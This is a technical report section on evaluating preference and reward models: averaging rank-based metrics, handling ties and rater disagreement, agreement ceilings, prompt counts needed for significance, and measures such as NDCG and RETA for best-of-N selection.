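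Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replies with an analogy. A university pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The ranks are ordinal and the pay steps are unequal, but the university can still calculate an average salary. Similarly, if market research showed that searchers would pay 1 cent when the first relevant result is at rank 1, half a cent when it is at rank 2, and a third of a cent when it is at rank 3, mean reciprocal rank would be the average revenue per query. Moffat concludes that researchers may average any score whose values have an outside justification. He reports that Sakai had similarly asked in 2020 why users couldn't regard Fuhr's two steps as equal. Moffat also finds equal spacing implausible as a general rule, because it would make a drop from rank 99 to rank 100 as serious as one from rank 1 to rank 2.

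In *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) reply that Moffat has misunderstood what an interval scale is. They say it needs equally spaced objects in the world as well as numbers with sensible gaps. They also require a conclusion to stay true under every change of numbers that the scale permits. The claim that one rod is longer than another meets this requirement because it holds in both metres and feet. If a score is only ordinal, any change that preserves the order is permitted, and such a change can alter the result of a comparison of averages.

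The dispute has affected peer review. In *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, Moffat (2023) reports that the chairs of a 2023 European conference asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that questioned averaging reciprocal rank. He also pressed Ferro by email on whether the professors' salaries can be averaged. Ferro held that they can't be if only the four pay levels exist. Moffat points out that averaging would presumably become legitimate if the university also offered $800, $900 and $950, even if no professor received those amounts. This is hard to accept, and it counts against requiring equal spacing for averaging.

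But Moffat's own condition is hard to meet for preference models. He allows reciprocal rank if there is a reason to value the second-best response half as much as the best, and evaluators of preference models rarely give one. Fuhr's example shows why this matters, if one preference model chooses the responses that people ranked 1st, 2nd and 4th on three prompts, and another chooses the 2nd each time.

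| Value of the responses ranked 1st to 4th | First model's average | Second model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 (reciprocal rank) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (equal steps) | 2.67 | 3 |
| 7, 6, 4, 1 (grades) | 4.67 | 6 |
| 9, 4, 3.5, 3.5 (grades) | 5.5 | 4 |

Reciprocal rank identifies the right model for the last set of grades but the wrong one for the set above it, while equal steps do the reverse. An evaluator who has grades can average them without making either assumption, provided a point represents about the same difference in quality everywhere on the scale.

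The formal objection to averaging doesn't apply to tau, rho or top-one accuracy when all the lists are the same length, because each metric's possible values are equally spaced. On a list of four responses, tau changes in steps of 0.33 and rho in steps of 0.2. An average tau is therefore a valid summary of how many pairs are ordered correctly, but the steps may not be equally important to a user.

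Without grades, an evaluator can report how often the model chose the response that people ranked first, second, third and fourth. If one model chooses the best response, one of the best two, and one of the best three at least as often as another model does, then it does at least as well under any values assigned to the ranks that decrease from first to fourth. In Fuhr's example, neither model meets this test, because the first chooses the best response more often and the second chooses one of the best two more often. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the human rankings alone which model selects better.

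## Ties and disagreement in human rankings

People often can't put four responses in the strict order that the examples so far have assumed. A labeler may find two summaries equally good, a question may have several correct answers, and two careful labelers may disagree. Labeling tasks tend to hide these ties and disagreements. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, argues that choosing between two outputs forces raters to break ties subjectively, which adds noise to the labels. Grading can be just as unreliable. The same paper cites an earlier video dataset whose raters, in one trial, agreed little more than chance would predict, and attributes this to borderline cases that could fall on either side of a grade boundary.

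Suppose the labelers who ranked the four responses A, B, C, D thought A and B were equally good, and put A first only because the form required an answer. Then Model 1, which ranked them B, A, C, D, made no mistake.

### Four ways to count a tie

With ties, a pair can be concordant (c), discordant (w), tied only by people (T_people), tied only by the model (T_model), or tied by both (T_both). The standard measures differ in how they treat the last three.

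- tau-a = (c − w) / all pairs
- tau-b = (c − w) / √[(c + w + T_people) × (c + w + T_model)]
- Goodman and Kruskal's gamma = (c − w) / (c + w)
- pairwise accuracy with ties dropped = c / (c + w)

The table applies the metrics to a human ranking with A and B tied for first place, then C, then D. Model 4 gives A and B the same score and orders the rest correctly. Model 5 gives A, B and C the same score and puts only D lower. The last column shows a measure from machine translation that counts a correctly predicted tie as a correct pair.

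| | c | w | tau-a | tau-b | gamma | Accuracy, ties dropped | Accuracy, ties credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (B A C D) | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1 | 100% | 83% |
| Model 2 (A B D C) | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 80% | 67% |
| Model 3 (A D C B) | 2 | 3 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.20 | 40% | 33% |
| Model 4 (A = B, C, D) | 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Model 5 (A = B = C, D) | 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1 | 100% | 67% |

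Tau-a keeps the tied pair in its denominator, so no model can score above 0.83 on this prompt. If people had tied three responses for first place, the limit would be 0.5. An average tau-a therefore depends on how many ties the dataset contains. Tau-b corrects for this, but only a model that reproduces the tie can score 1.

Gamma ignores every tied pair, and accuracy with ties dropped is the same measure on a scale from 0 to 1. Dropping the tie makes each remaining mistake count for more. Model 2's swap, for example, is now one error in five pairs instead of one in six. Dropping the tie also separates Models 1 and 2, which both had an accuracy of 83% under the forced order and now have 100% and 80%.

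Gamma's weakness is that it gives Model 5 a perfect score even though the model does not distinguish the best response from the third-best. A model can raise its gamma by giving responses equal scores whenever it is uncertain which is better. This matters little for an ordinary preference model, whose scores almost never tie, but a great deal for a language model that rates responses from 1 to 10.

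### Credit for predicting a tie

Machine translation researchers had to deal with this problem because their experts score translations by counting errors, and many translations have none. In the English–German data that *Ties Matter* analyses, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same sentence have tied human scores. The paper gives an example of six items that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, getting one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, missing all six ties. The two metrics have nearly the same tau-b (0.78 and 0.77), and the second gets a perfect 1 under gamma's formula, which the field's annual evaluation used in 2013.

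The paper proposes the measure in the table's last column:

accuracy with ties credited = (c + T_both) / all pairs

On the six items, it gives the two metrics 93% and 60%.

It also fixes a problem with averaging tau-b across prompts. If a model gives every response to a prompt the same score, tau-b has a zero in its denominator, and in practice that prompt is left out of the average. A model can then raise its average by giving tied scores on the prompts it finds hardest. When the researchers rounded one metric's scores into a few coarse buckets, its average tau-b rose sharply because difficult sentences dropped out. In the 2022 evaluation, a metric called MaTESe beat another called Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the 773 sentences they shared, Metric-X won by 0.296 to 0.281. The problem should be worse with lists of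 four responses, because a coarse judge can more easily give the same score to four responses than to fifteen.

Giving credit for correctly predicted ties puts models that never predict ties at a disadvantage. *Ties Matter* therefore adds tie calibration, which treats two responses as tied if their scores differ by less than a threshold. To set the threshold, the evaluator tries every gap between two of the model's scores and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy.

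The choice of measure changed how the metrics ranked. A metric based on GPT-4 ranked first of 18 on tau-b, sixth on calibrated accuracy, and fifteenth on an older version of tau that counts a metric's ties as errors. Calibrated accuracy has a high floor because a large enough threshold ties every pair. A dummy metric that tied every pair scored 0.534, and the best real metric scored 0.605, 15% of the way from the dummy's score to a perfect score. One metric with a negative tau-b also scored 0.534. Papers that report calibrated accuracy should also report the share of tied pairs.

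The best threshold also varies between datasets. For Chinese–English, the threshold from one year's data didn't suit the next year's, probably because the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%. Ties made by a threshold can also be inconsistent. If a gap of 1 counts as a tie and three responses score 1, 2 and 3, the second response ties with both of the others, but they don't tie with each other.

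An evaluator could choose the threshold in advance for preference models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, because a gap in score corresponds to a predicted probability. A gap of 0.4 means the model predicts that 60% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response, so an evaluator who regards a 60–40 split as a tie can use 0.4 for every such model. This would avoid fitting the threshold to the test data, but it would penalise models whose predicted probabilities are too extreme.

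Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, later criticised the tie-crediting measure, which Deutsch had helped to design. In a 2024 English–German test of 26 metrics, the measure gave sixth place to a deliberately handicapped metric that was given only the translation, not the original text. On 2023 data, it ranked two new rounds of human ratings only fifth and eighth, behind several automatic metrics. Dilanni and Deutsch attribute the handicapped metric's high rank to small differences between translations. The measure counts a pair in which one translation has a misplaced comma and the other has no errors as heavily as a pair in which one translation is nonsense.

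Dilanni and Deutsch propose taking the difference in score for each pair of translations of the same sentence, pooling these differences over all sentences, and computing Pearson's correlation between the human differences and the metric's. This method ranked the handicapped metric sixteenth and the human ratings first and second. However, one extreme score can distort it, and for English–Spanish it moved the handicapped metric up from tenth to seventh. They consider the English–Spanish result less reliable because many of the Spanish translations had perfect human scores.

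Such a correlation requires grades, not just an order. If an evaluator of preference models has only orders and ties, it is probably best to drop the human ties when the models give continuous scores, and to credit predicted ties when the models give only coarse judgments.

### Two joint winners

If people rank A and B joint first, top-one accuracy should count either choice as correct. Model 1 then scores 1 instead of 0. If the evaluator arbitrarily picks one of the two as the only correct answer, even a perfect model has only a 50% chance of matching it. Leaving the prompt out avoids this problem but loses information about whether the model avoids C and D. Counting both A and B as correct raises the chance level on that prompt from 25% to 50%, which the evaluator has to allow for. Regret needs no special rule, because A and B have the same grade.

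The model's scores can tie too. Malik and colleagues give a language-model judge half a point if the correct response shares the top rating with one other response, a third if it ties with two others, and a quarter if all four tie. The judge would get the same scores on average if ties were broken at random. When there are joint winners, this method extends naturally to the share of the model's top-rated responses that are winners, which gives Model 5 a score of two thirds.

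Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, also contains 102 prompts with several correct answers, in a subset called Ties. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. The score is a weighted combination of two tests:

1. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one.
2. The margin between the correct and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

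Suppose two preference models score four answers as follows.

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Margin | Spread among correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Model Y | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Both pass the first test, but only Model X passes the second. The difference doesn't matter in best-of-N selection, because both models would return "red", but it matters in training. If group relative policy optimisation standardised these scores, Model X would give violet a reward of 0.20 and brown −1.66. Model Y would give violet −0.71 and brown −0.96, so it would discourage a correct answer almost as strongly as a wrong one. Malik and colleagues similarly justify the rule by arguing that the push toward correct answers should be stronger than the push toward one favorite among them.

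A model can do much worse on Ties than on other tests. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, for example, scores 96.6 on the benchmark's test of staying on topic but 67.4 on Ties. Training data has a large effect on Ties scores. Malik and colleagues trained preference models from the same 7-billion-parameter language model on each of two datasets and on both together. The best models scored 56.0 with one dataset, 62.4 with the other and 87.6 with both. Coarse ratings hurt a judge's score on most tests but can help on Ties, because a judge that gives every correct answer a 10 has no spread among those ratings.

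### The most a perfect model can score

Disagreement between raters limits the score of any model. Suppose each rater matches the majority view on a pair with probability p, independently of other raters. Two raters agree if both match it or both depart from it, so the probability that they agree is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

If two raters agree on 75% of pairs, and each independently picks the majority view with the same probability p on every pair, then p is (1 + √0.5)/2, or about 0.85. A model that always predicted the majority view would therefore match one rater's labels on about 85% of pairs.

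| Two raters agree on | Highest expected accuracy | Highest expected tau |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 82% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 85% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.77 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.89 |

The ceiling is higher than the agreement between raters because comparing a model with a rater involves one noisy judgment instead of two. A model that agrees with people more often than they agree with one another therefore isn't necessarily a better judge than they are. *TaP* (2025), which describes a method of generating preference data, measured agreement on 300 samples. Human annotators agreed with one another on nearly 80%, and the highest agreement between a human and a language model was 90.33%. Human agreement of 80% would put the ceiling at 89%, so given the sampling error on 300 samples, that language model was already about as good as this test could show.

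The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If half the pairs were obvious to everyone and raters split evenly on the rest, they would still agree on 75% of pairs, but the ceiling would be 75% rather than 85%. In general, 75% agreement puts the ceiling between 75% and 85%. How difficulty varies across pairs also determines whether hiring more raters would help. If all pairs are equally hard, taking the majority vote of three raters raises the ceiling from 85% to 94%, and five raise it to about 98%. If the disagreement comes entirely from evenly split pairs, extra raters don't raise it.

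### Close calls at the top

Good language models often write several good answers to a prompt, so the closest comparisons may be concentrated at the top of the list. First-place labels would then be much less reliable than labels on the average pair. The Bradley–Terry formula extends to lists by setting the probability that a rater puts a response first equal to the exponential of its quality divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the responses' qualities.

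| Qualities of A, B, C, D | Average ceiling on pairs | Ceiling on top-one accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.8, 1, −1 (close at the top) | 79% | 45% |
| 1, −1, −1.8, −2 (close at the bottom) | 79% | 80% |

The same six gaps occur in both rows, so raters are equally consistent on pairs. But in the first row a perfect model would match one rater's first choice less than half the time. Overall agreement doesn't distinguish these two cases, so evaluators who use top-one accuracy should have a second person label the first choices.

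In the translation data in *Ties Matter*, ties are concentrated among the best translations. Across its three language pairs, between 66% and 77% of ties were between two translations with no errors. The scoring method exaggerates this concentration because it counts errors, and no translation can have fewer than zero.

However, the noisiest labels are often the least important. In the first row, a preference model that chose B instead of A would lose only 0.2 in quality, so a model can select responses very well and still have low top-one accuracy.

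Some researchers remove the disagreements instead. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark covering text, images, video and other media, discarded 15% of samples because annotators couldn't reach a consensus. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the close calls that a deployed model will face.

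### Raters with different tastes

The ceiling calculation treats the majority view as the truth and every other view as error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists this among the assumptions behind the usual training method, and notes that a growing body of work rejects it because people sometimes disagree about values. If 60% of readers want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, asking more readers will confirm the majority preference but won't make the short answer right for the other 40%. Differences in taste can account for much of an apparent ceiling. On Personalized RewardBench, for example, the best model became nearly perfect once it was told what each user wanted.

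The combined ranking can also depend on how raters' judgments are combined. Suppose three raters grade A 5 and B 4, and two raters grade A 1 and B 6. A majority vote puts A first, but B has the higher average, 4.8 against 3.4. Sometimes the majority preferences have no consistent order. If three raters rank the responses A B C D, B C A D and C A B D, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any strict order contradicts at least one of these majorities, so a model can match the majority on at most five of the six pairs.

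Evaluators can check how similar rankings are before merging them. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) collected preferences from four experienced data scientists, formed a consensus ranking, and used Kendall's W to check that the four agreed well enough. W is 1 if all raters give the same order. Four raters who rank at random average 0.25, not 0, so a W of 0.3 would indicate almost no agreement. If two raters rank A B C D and the other two rank D C B A, W is 0 and a consensus ranking would be meaningless.

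An alternative is to keep the split in raters' votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several annotations per comparison and turns the votes into soft labels, such as 0.6 if three of five raters prefer A. An evaluator can compare these labels with the model's predicted probabilities. In that case, a model that gives A a 95% chance of being preferred agrees with the majority but is far too confident. Machine translation has moved in a similar direction for comparing whole systems. According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), the official measure in 2024 was soft pairwise accuracy, which replaces right-or-wrong scoring with a comparison based on statistical significance.

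Soft labels still can't separate differences of taste from carelessness, since a 60–40 split could come from either. Asking the same raters again would help tell them apart. If raters repeat their own answers 95% of the time but agree with one another only 75% of the time, most of the disagreement is between people, and the evaluator should score the model against each group of raters separately. If they repeat their own answers only 75% of the time, they may not have had a stable preference for the model to predict, a more basic doubt that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises.

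## How many prompts each measure needs to separate two models

Even if raters never disagreed, a preference model's average score would depend partly on which prompts were in the test, so the better of two models can score lower by chance. A measure's sensitivity is how reliably it separates two models of different quality on a given number of prompts. The measures that best reflect what a user gets from best-of-N selection are often the least sensitive.

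### Standard errors and shared prompts

The usual measure of uncertainty in an average over P prompts is its standard error, s/√P, where s is the standard deviation of the scores across prompts. Top-one accuracy is 0 or 1 on each prompt, so s is 0.5 for a model that is right half the time. The standard error is then 0.05 on 100 prompts and 0.016 on 1,000. A result of 50% on 100 prompts is compatible with a true accuracy from about 40% to 60%.

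To plan a comparison, an evaluator chooses two error rates. At 5% significance, a test will wrongly report a difference between two equal models one time in 20. At 80% power, it will detect a real difference of the expected size four times in five. If each model is tested on its own random sample of prompts, the number of prompts per model is about

n = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) / d²

Here d is the true difference between the two averages. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's cut-offs for those error rates. Halving the difference quadruples the number of prompts needed. The top two configurations on *RMGAP* had top-one accuracies of 49.27% and 49.16%, and confirming a gap that small would take more than three million prompts per model.

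Evaluators normally test both models on the same prompts, which reduces the number of prompts needed because some prompts are hard for every model. If the two models' scores have a correlation of r across prompts, s₁² + s₂² in the formula becomes s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁ × s₂. When the spreads are similar and r is 0.5, half as many prompts are enough.

The paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty directly from the data. The evaluator records the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt, then draws P prompts at random with replacement and averages their differences. Repeating the draw a thousand or more times shows how much the average depends on the choice of prompts. If the middle 95% of these averages lie on the same side of zero, the difference is significant at about the 5% level. The method doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, so it suits tau, which has only seven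 possible values on a list of four. The evaluator has to draw whole prompts rather than individual pairs, because the six pairs from one prompt aren't independent.

### A worked example

The Mallows model is a standard description of noisy rankings. It starts from a correct order and multiplies an order's probability by a factor phi for each discordant pair, where phi ranges from 0 (perfect rankings) to 1 (random rankings). With phi at 0.5, Model 1's order (one discordant pair) is half as likely as the correct one, and Model 3's (three discordant pairs) is an eighth as likely.

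Suppose one preference model ranks four responses with a phi of 0.5 and a slightly worse one with a phi of 0.6.

| | phi = 0.5 | phi = 0.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean discordant pairs, out of 6 | 1.64 | 1.95 | 0.315 |
| Variance of discordant pairs | 1.62 | 1.83 | |
| Mean tau | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.105 |
| Top-one accuracy | 0.533 | 0.460 | 0.074 |
| Variance of top-one score | 0.249 | 0.248 | |

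For discordant pairs, the formula gives 7.85 × (1.62 + 1.83)/0.315², or about 270 prompts per model. Tau and pairwise accuracy need the same number because they are rescaled counts of discordant pairs, and rescaling changes the difference between the models and the noise by the same factor. For top-one accuracy, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.249 + 0.248)/0.074², or about 720. If both models answer the same prompts and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, these numbers fall to about 140 and 360. Noisy human labels would raise all of them.

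Top-one accuracy needs more prompts because each prompt gives only one yes-or-no result, while pairwise accuracy averages six. The standard deviation from prompt to prompt is 0.50 for top-one accuracy and only about 0.22 for pairwise accuracy. This difference outweighs the larger gap between the two models on top-one accuracy, which is 7.4 percentage points, compared with 5.2 on pairwise accuracy. For the better model, the six overlapping pairs from one prompt give an average as precise as about 4.4 pairs from separate prompts would.

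Tau's advantage shrinks when the evaluator counts comparisons instead of prompts. Annotators can find the best of four responses with three comparisons, while a full ranking takes up to five. The test then needs up to about 1,370 comparisons per model for tau and 2,150 for top-one accuracy, so top-one accuracy needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons, though it needs 2.6 times as many prompts. Longer lists can also be worth the extra labelling. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that, with a fixed annotation budget, measures based on more responses per prompt better predicted how well optimisation against a preference model would turn out.

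The Mallows model favours tau by construction. Tau depends only on the number of discordant pairs, and under this model that number is a sufficient statistic, meaning it contains all the information about phi in a ranking. For example, the three orders with exactly one discordant pair, B A C D, A C B D and A B D C, are equally likely whatever phi is, so knowing which of them a model produced gives no further evidence about its phi. Top-one accuracy scores the first of these orders 0 and the other two 1, which adds only noise under this model.

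### Two models that differ only at the top

Real preference models may not spread their errors so evenly. Suppose two models always put A and B in the first two places. One puts A first on 80% of prompts and the other on 70%, and both order C and D at random. The models differ in quality only in how they order A and B, so the order of C and D adds noise to any measure that counts it.

| Prompts needed per model | phi of 0.5 against 0.6 | Difference only in the first two places |
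|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, pairwise accuracy | 270 | 680 |
| Spearman's rho | 290 | 680 |
| NDCG, gains 3, 2, 1, 0 | 330 | 300 |
| Regret, evenly spaced grades | 500 | 290 |
| Reciprocal rank | 570 | 290 |
| Top-one accuracy | 720 | 290 |

Tau now needs more than twice as many prompts as top-one accuracy. Standard NDCG needs only slightly more prompts than the best measure in each column. Its logarithmic discount makes it a safe choice here for an evaluator who doesn't know where in the rankings the two models differ.

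NDCG is a weaker hedge on longer lists. With ten responses, if both models order the other eight at random, top-one accuracy still needs 290 prompts, while NDCG with evenly spaced gains needs about 2,800 and tau about 26,000. So which measure is most sensitive depends on where the two models' errors differ, which an evaluator usually learns only after running the test.

### Discriminative power

Search-engine researchers have studied sensitivity for longer, mostly with real systems. *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap* (Sakai, 2006) introduced a method that takes many systems' results on the same queries and runs a bootstrap test on every pair of systems. The share of pairs that differ significantly on a measure is that measure's discriminative power. The older swap method compares the systems on two sets of queries and checks how often the winner changes. The bootstrap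 method gives similar results, according to *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests* (2007), and can also estimate how large a score difference must be to count as significant.

In *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2007), Sakai used the best entry from each of 15 teams, which gives 105 pairs, and drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from about 50 queries. He left out the teams' other entries partly because two entries from one team can be almost identical. Preference-model leaderboards that list several sizes of one model have the same problem. Even if all 15 systems were equally good, tests at the 5% level would falsely report about five differences among the 105 pairs.

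Sakai found that NDCG loses sensitivity when its logarithm has a large base. In the version he tested, a base of 10 gives the first ten places full weight. Every complete ranking of ten or fewer responses would then get a perfect score, so NDCG could not separate two models however many prompts were used.

Reciprocal rank does badly in several of these studies. Sakai (2007), in *On the Properties of Evaluation Metrics for Finding One Highly Relevant Document*, compared five measures on four datasets and found it the least discriminative. *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that it usually separates fewer systems than NDCG because it produces many ties and uses the labels inefficiently. Wen, Lou and colleagues' results are similar, although the items in their rankings are optimised language models. They used both Spearman's rho and reciprocal rank to describe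 how well accuracy predicts the outcome of optimisation, and the margins of error were 1.3 to 2.5 times as wide for reciprocal rank as for rho.

Even sensitive measures can need hundreds of queries. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026) estimated power by repeatedly drawing random subsets of queries and testing 66 pairs of systems on each subset. With 100 queries, a version of NDCG cut off at five places detected a difference 23% of the time for the median pair. Reaching 80% took a median of 625 queries. Power also rose with the length of the reference list. With 100 queries, the same measure had a median power of 11% for lists of four to ten items and 43% for lists of more than 20. The systems tested were retrieval systems, so the figures don't carry over directly to preference models, but they suggest that a test with 100 short lists will often miss real differences.

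High discriminative power doesn't make a measure valid. The average length of the chosen response would separate many pairs of preference models with very few prompts, even though it uses no human labels. *Rank-Deviation Quality* acknowledges that the greater sensitivity of its proposed measure doesn't establish that the differences it detects matter to users.

### Breaking ties in reciprocal rank

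Diaz designed lexicographic precision to make reciprocal rank more sensitive. It breaks a tie at the top by looking at the next place down. He tested it on 18 datasets of search and recommendation results. Two systems answering the same request had equal reciprocal ranks between 15% and 81% of the time, depending on the dataset. With lexicographic precision, fewer than 5% of comparisons were tied in 16 of the 18 datasets.

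Fewer ties led to more statistically significant differences, but not in every case. Diaz tried two versions of the rule. The table gives the share of system pairs that each version separated in four of the datasets, using a test that allows for multiple comparisons.

| Dataset | Reciprocal rank | Wins weighted by difference in reciprocal rank | All wins equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| News search, 2004 | 23.6% | 27.4% | 27.3% |
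| Web search, 2014 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Document search, 2021 | 4.5% | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| Passage search, 2020 | 28.4% | 37.5% | 40.9% |

The weighted version separated more pairs than reciprocal rank in 15 of the 18 datasets and fewer in two. The version with equal wins did better in 12 and worse in six, sometimes by a wide margin. Diaz's summary that both versions outperform reciprocal rank overstates the second's results.

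The four-response examples suggest that breaking ties by the lower places helps only if those places carry information about which model is better, and can otherwise increase the number of prompts needed. Suppose two models rank responses to the same prompts, make their errors independently, and get one point for each win. In the Mallows example, comparing only the quality of their first choices takes about 610 prompts, and the tie-break reduces that to about 480. In the example where the models differ only in the first two places, the tie-break increases the number from 290 to 530, because it settles ties by how each model happened to order C and D.

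In search, the relevant results after the first one often predict which system has the better reciprocal rank. Diaz tested this by hiding the first relevant result in each list and predicting from the rest. The predictions were right 59% to 93% of the time, and more than 78% of the time in all but two datasets. This report has no comparable figures for preference models, but an evaluator with full rankings could run the same check by removing the human favourite from each list and testing whether agreement on the rest predicts which model was better at picking the favourite.

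### RETA and the top quarter

Measuring the quality of several of the preference model's top-ranked responses, instead of only one, also reduces noise. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, propose RETA, short for "reliable at η", where η is a fraction such as one quarter. For each prompt, the evaluator takes the top η of responses by the preference model's scores, averages their quality, and divides by the average quality of all the responses. RETA is the average of this ratio over prompts, and a random ordering scores 1.

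The grades in the running example are 7, 6, 4 and 1, which average 4.5. When η is one half, Models 1 and 2 both keep A and B and score 6.5/4.5 = 1.44, while Model 3 keeps A and D and scores 0.89. When η is one quarter, only the chosen response counts, and Models 1, 2 and 3 score 1.33, 1.56 and 1.56.

RETA is meant for much longer lists. It is formally defined as the limit as the number of responses grows without bound. Chen and colleagues prove that this limit exists when quality scores are bounded. For their main benchmark, they selected 100 varied prompts from a public dataset of requests to an assistant and had a small chat model, Llama2-7b-Chat, write 256 responses to each. GPT-4 rated each response ten times on a scale from 1 to 10, and they averaged the ratings. Labeling all 25,600 responses cost $199.30, and anyone can use those labels to test a new preference model without buying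 more. To estimate the limit, they repeatedly draw between about 121 and 201 of the 256 responses and average the results.

Ten preference models were compared on RETA and on two familiar measures of the chosen response, NDCG and reciprocal rank. In this comparison, both familiar measures depend only on where GPT-4's ratings place the preference model's first choice. Both were then recomputed using the model's second choice.

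| Preference model | RETA at ¼ | RETA rank | NDCG rank, first choice | NDCG rank, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 1.063 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deberta-0.3B | 1.061 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| RMv1-7B | 1.057 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| RM5H-7B | 1.056 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| RMEns-3x7B | 1.056 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| RMv3-7B | 1.055 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| RMv2-7B | 1.054 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Ziya-7B | 1.039 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| RAFT-3B | 1.036 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
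| Pythia-1.4B | 1.032 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

RM5H-7B rose from seventh to second on NDCG and from ninth to second on reciprocal rank. RMEns-3x7B, which combines three other models, fell from second to sixth on NDCG. The two NDCG rankings agree on the order of 33 of the 45 pairs of models, a tau of 0.47. Chen and colleagues conclude that measures of a single response are too unstable to trust.

Much of the instability could come from having only 100 prompts. With 256 responses, reciprocal rank is close to zero unless the model picks one of the very best. RMEns-3x7B's average fell from 0.122 to 0.072, which could happen if its choice went from the best response to a mediocre one on just five prompts. More prompts would make both rankings more stable. The rankings might still differ, because a model's first and second choices can differ in quality, but only the first choice matters for best-of-N selection.

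RETA's scores are also close together. GPT-4's ratings, used as a perfect preference model, score only 1.184, so after rescaling against chance, Starling-7B scores 0.34 and Pythia-1.4B scores 0.18. Six of the other models fall between 0.29 and 0.33. Averaging 64 responses per prompt removes most of the noise from individual responses but none from the choice of prompts. Ziya-7B came second on another benchmark, made from 20 two-turn conversations, which could reflect a real strength in conversation or the small number of prompts.

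Chen and colleagues support RETA by comparing its ranking of models with the ranking from a separate test, in which GPT-4 compared each model's top 64 responses with its own answers. The two rankings agree on 40 of the 45 pairs of models. Pairwise accuracy over all the responses and NDCG on the first choice each agree with the test on 35. RETA's advantage is modest, and it arises partly because the test, like RETA, scores the top quarter of responses and uses the same judge.

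### Relevance against precision

More prompts reduce noise, but they don't correct a measure that measures the wrong thing. On lists of four, a model that always picks the best response but orders the other three at random averages a tau of 0.5. A model that always makes Model 1's mistake never returns the best response, yet its tau is 0.67. A larger test would only make the second model more likely to get the higher tau.

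RETA involves the same trade-off. Deberta-0.3B ranks second when η, the fraction of responses kept, is one quarter, and it beats Starling-7B when η is larger than about a third. The quality of its selections declines as η shrinks, and Chen and colleagues suggest that such a small model can't tell the best responses apart. A developer who keeps the top third of responses as training data could reasonably choose Deberta-0.3B, but it looks like a poor choice for best-of-16 selection, even though RETA at an η of one quarter puts it almost level with the leader. The winner among 16 random responses is, on average, about 6% from the top by the model's own scores. The responses kept at an η of about one eighth have the same average position, so that setting would be a closer match, though the estimates get noisier as η shrinks.

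With only one or two hundred prompts, an evaluator may pick the better selector more often by using a broad measure such as tau or NDCG than by using top-one accuracy, if models that are good at identifying the best response also tend to rank the rest well. With several thousand prompts, the evaluator does not need this assumption and can measure the chosen response directly.

Extra responses can also make a direct measure more precise. To estimate the result of best-of-4 selection, an evaluator can label 16 responses to each prompt, run the selection on all 1,820 possible sets of four, and average the quality of the winners. Chen and colleagues credit the method to WebGPT, an earlier project on answering questions with a web browser. The average still estimates the quality of a single chosen response, but it depends less on which four responses the language model happened to write. This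 requires four times as many labels per prompt and does not reduce the noise from the choice of prompts.

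## Where a model's errors lie and how many candidates it chooses from

Even with unlimited prompts, two measures may rank preference models differently. The rankings match if each model's errors fall evenly on good and bad responses, but they can differ if a model's errors are concentrated on a few bad responses that it scores far too highly. Which model is better may then depend on how many candidates the system generates.

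### Errors spread evenly

Suppose a model's score for a response is the response's true quality plus random noise. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the noise is independent of quality. Let r be the correlation between score and quality among responses to one prompt. Then

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

average quality of the best-of-N choice = r × e_N

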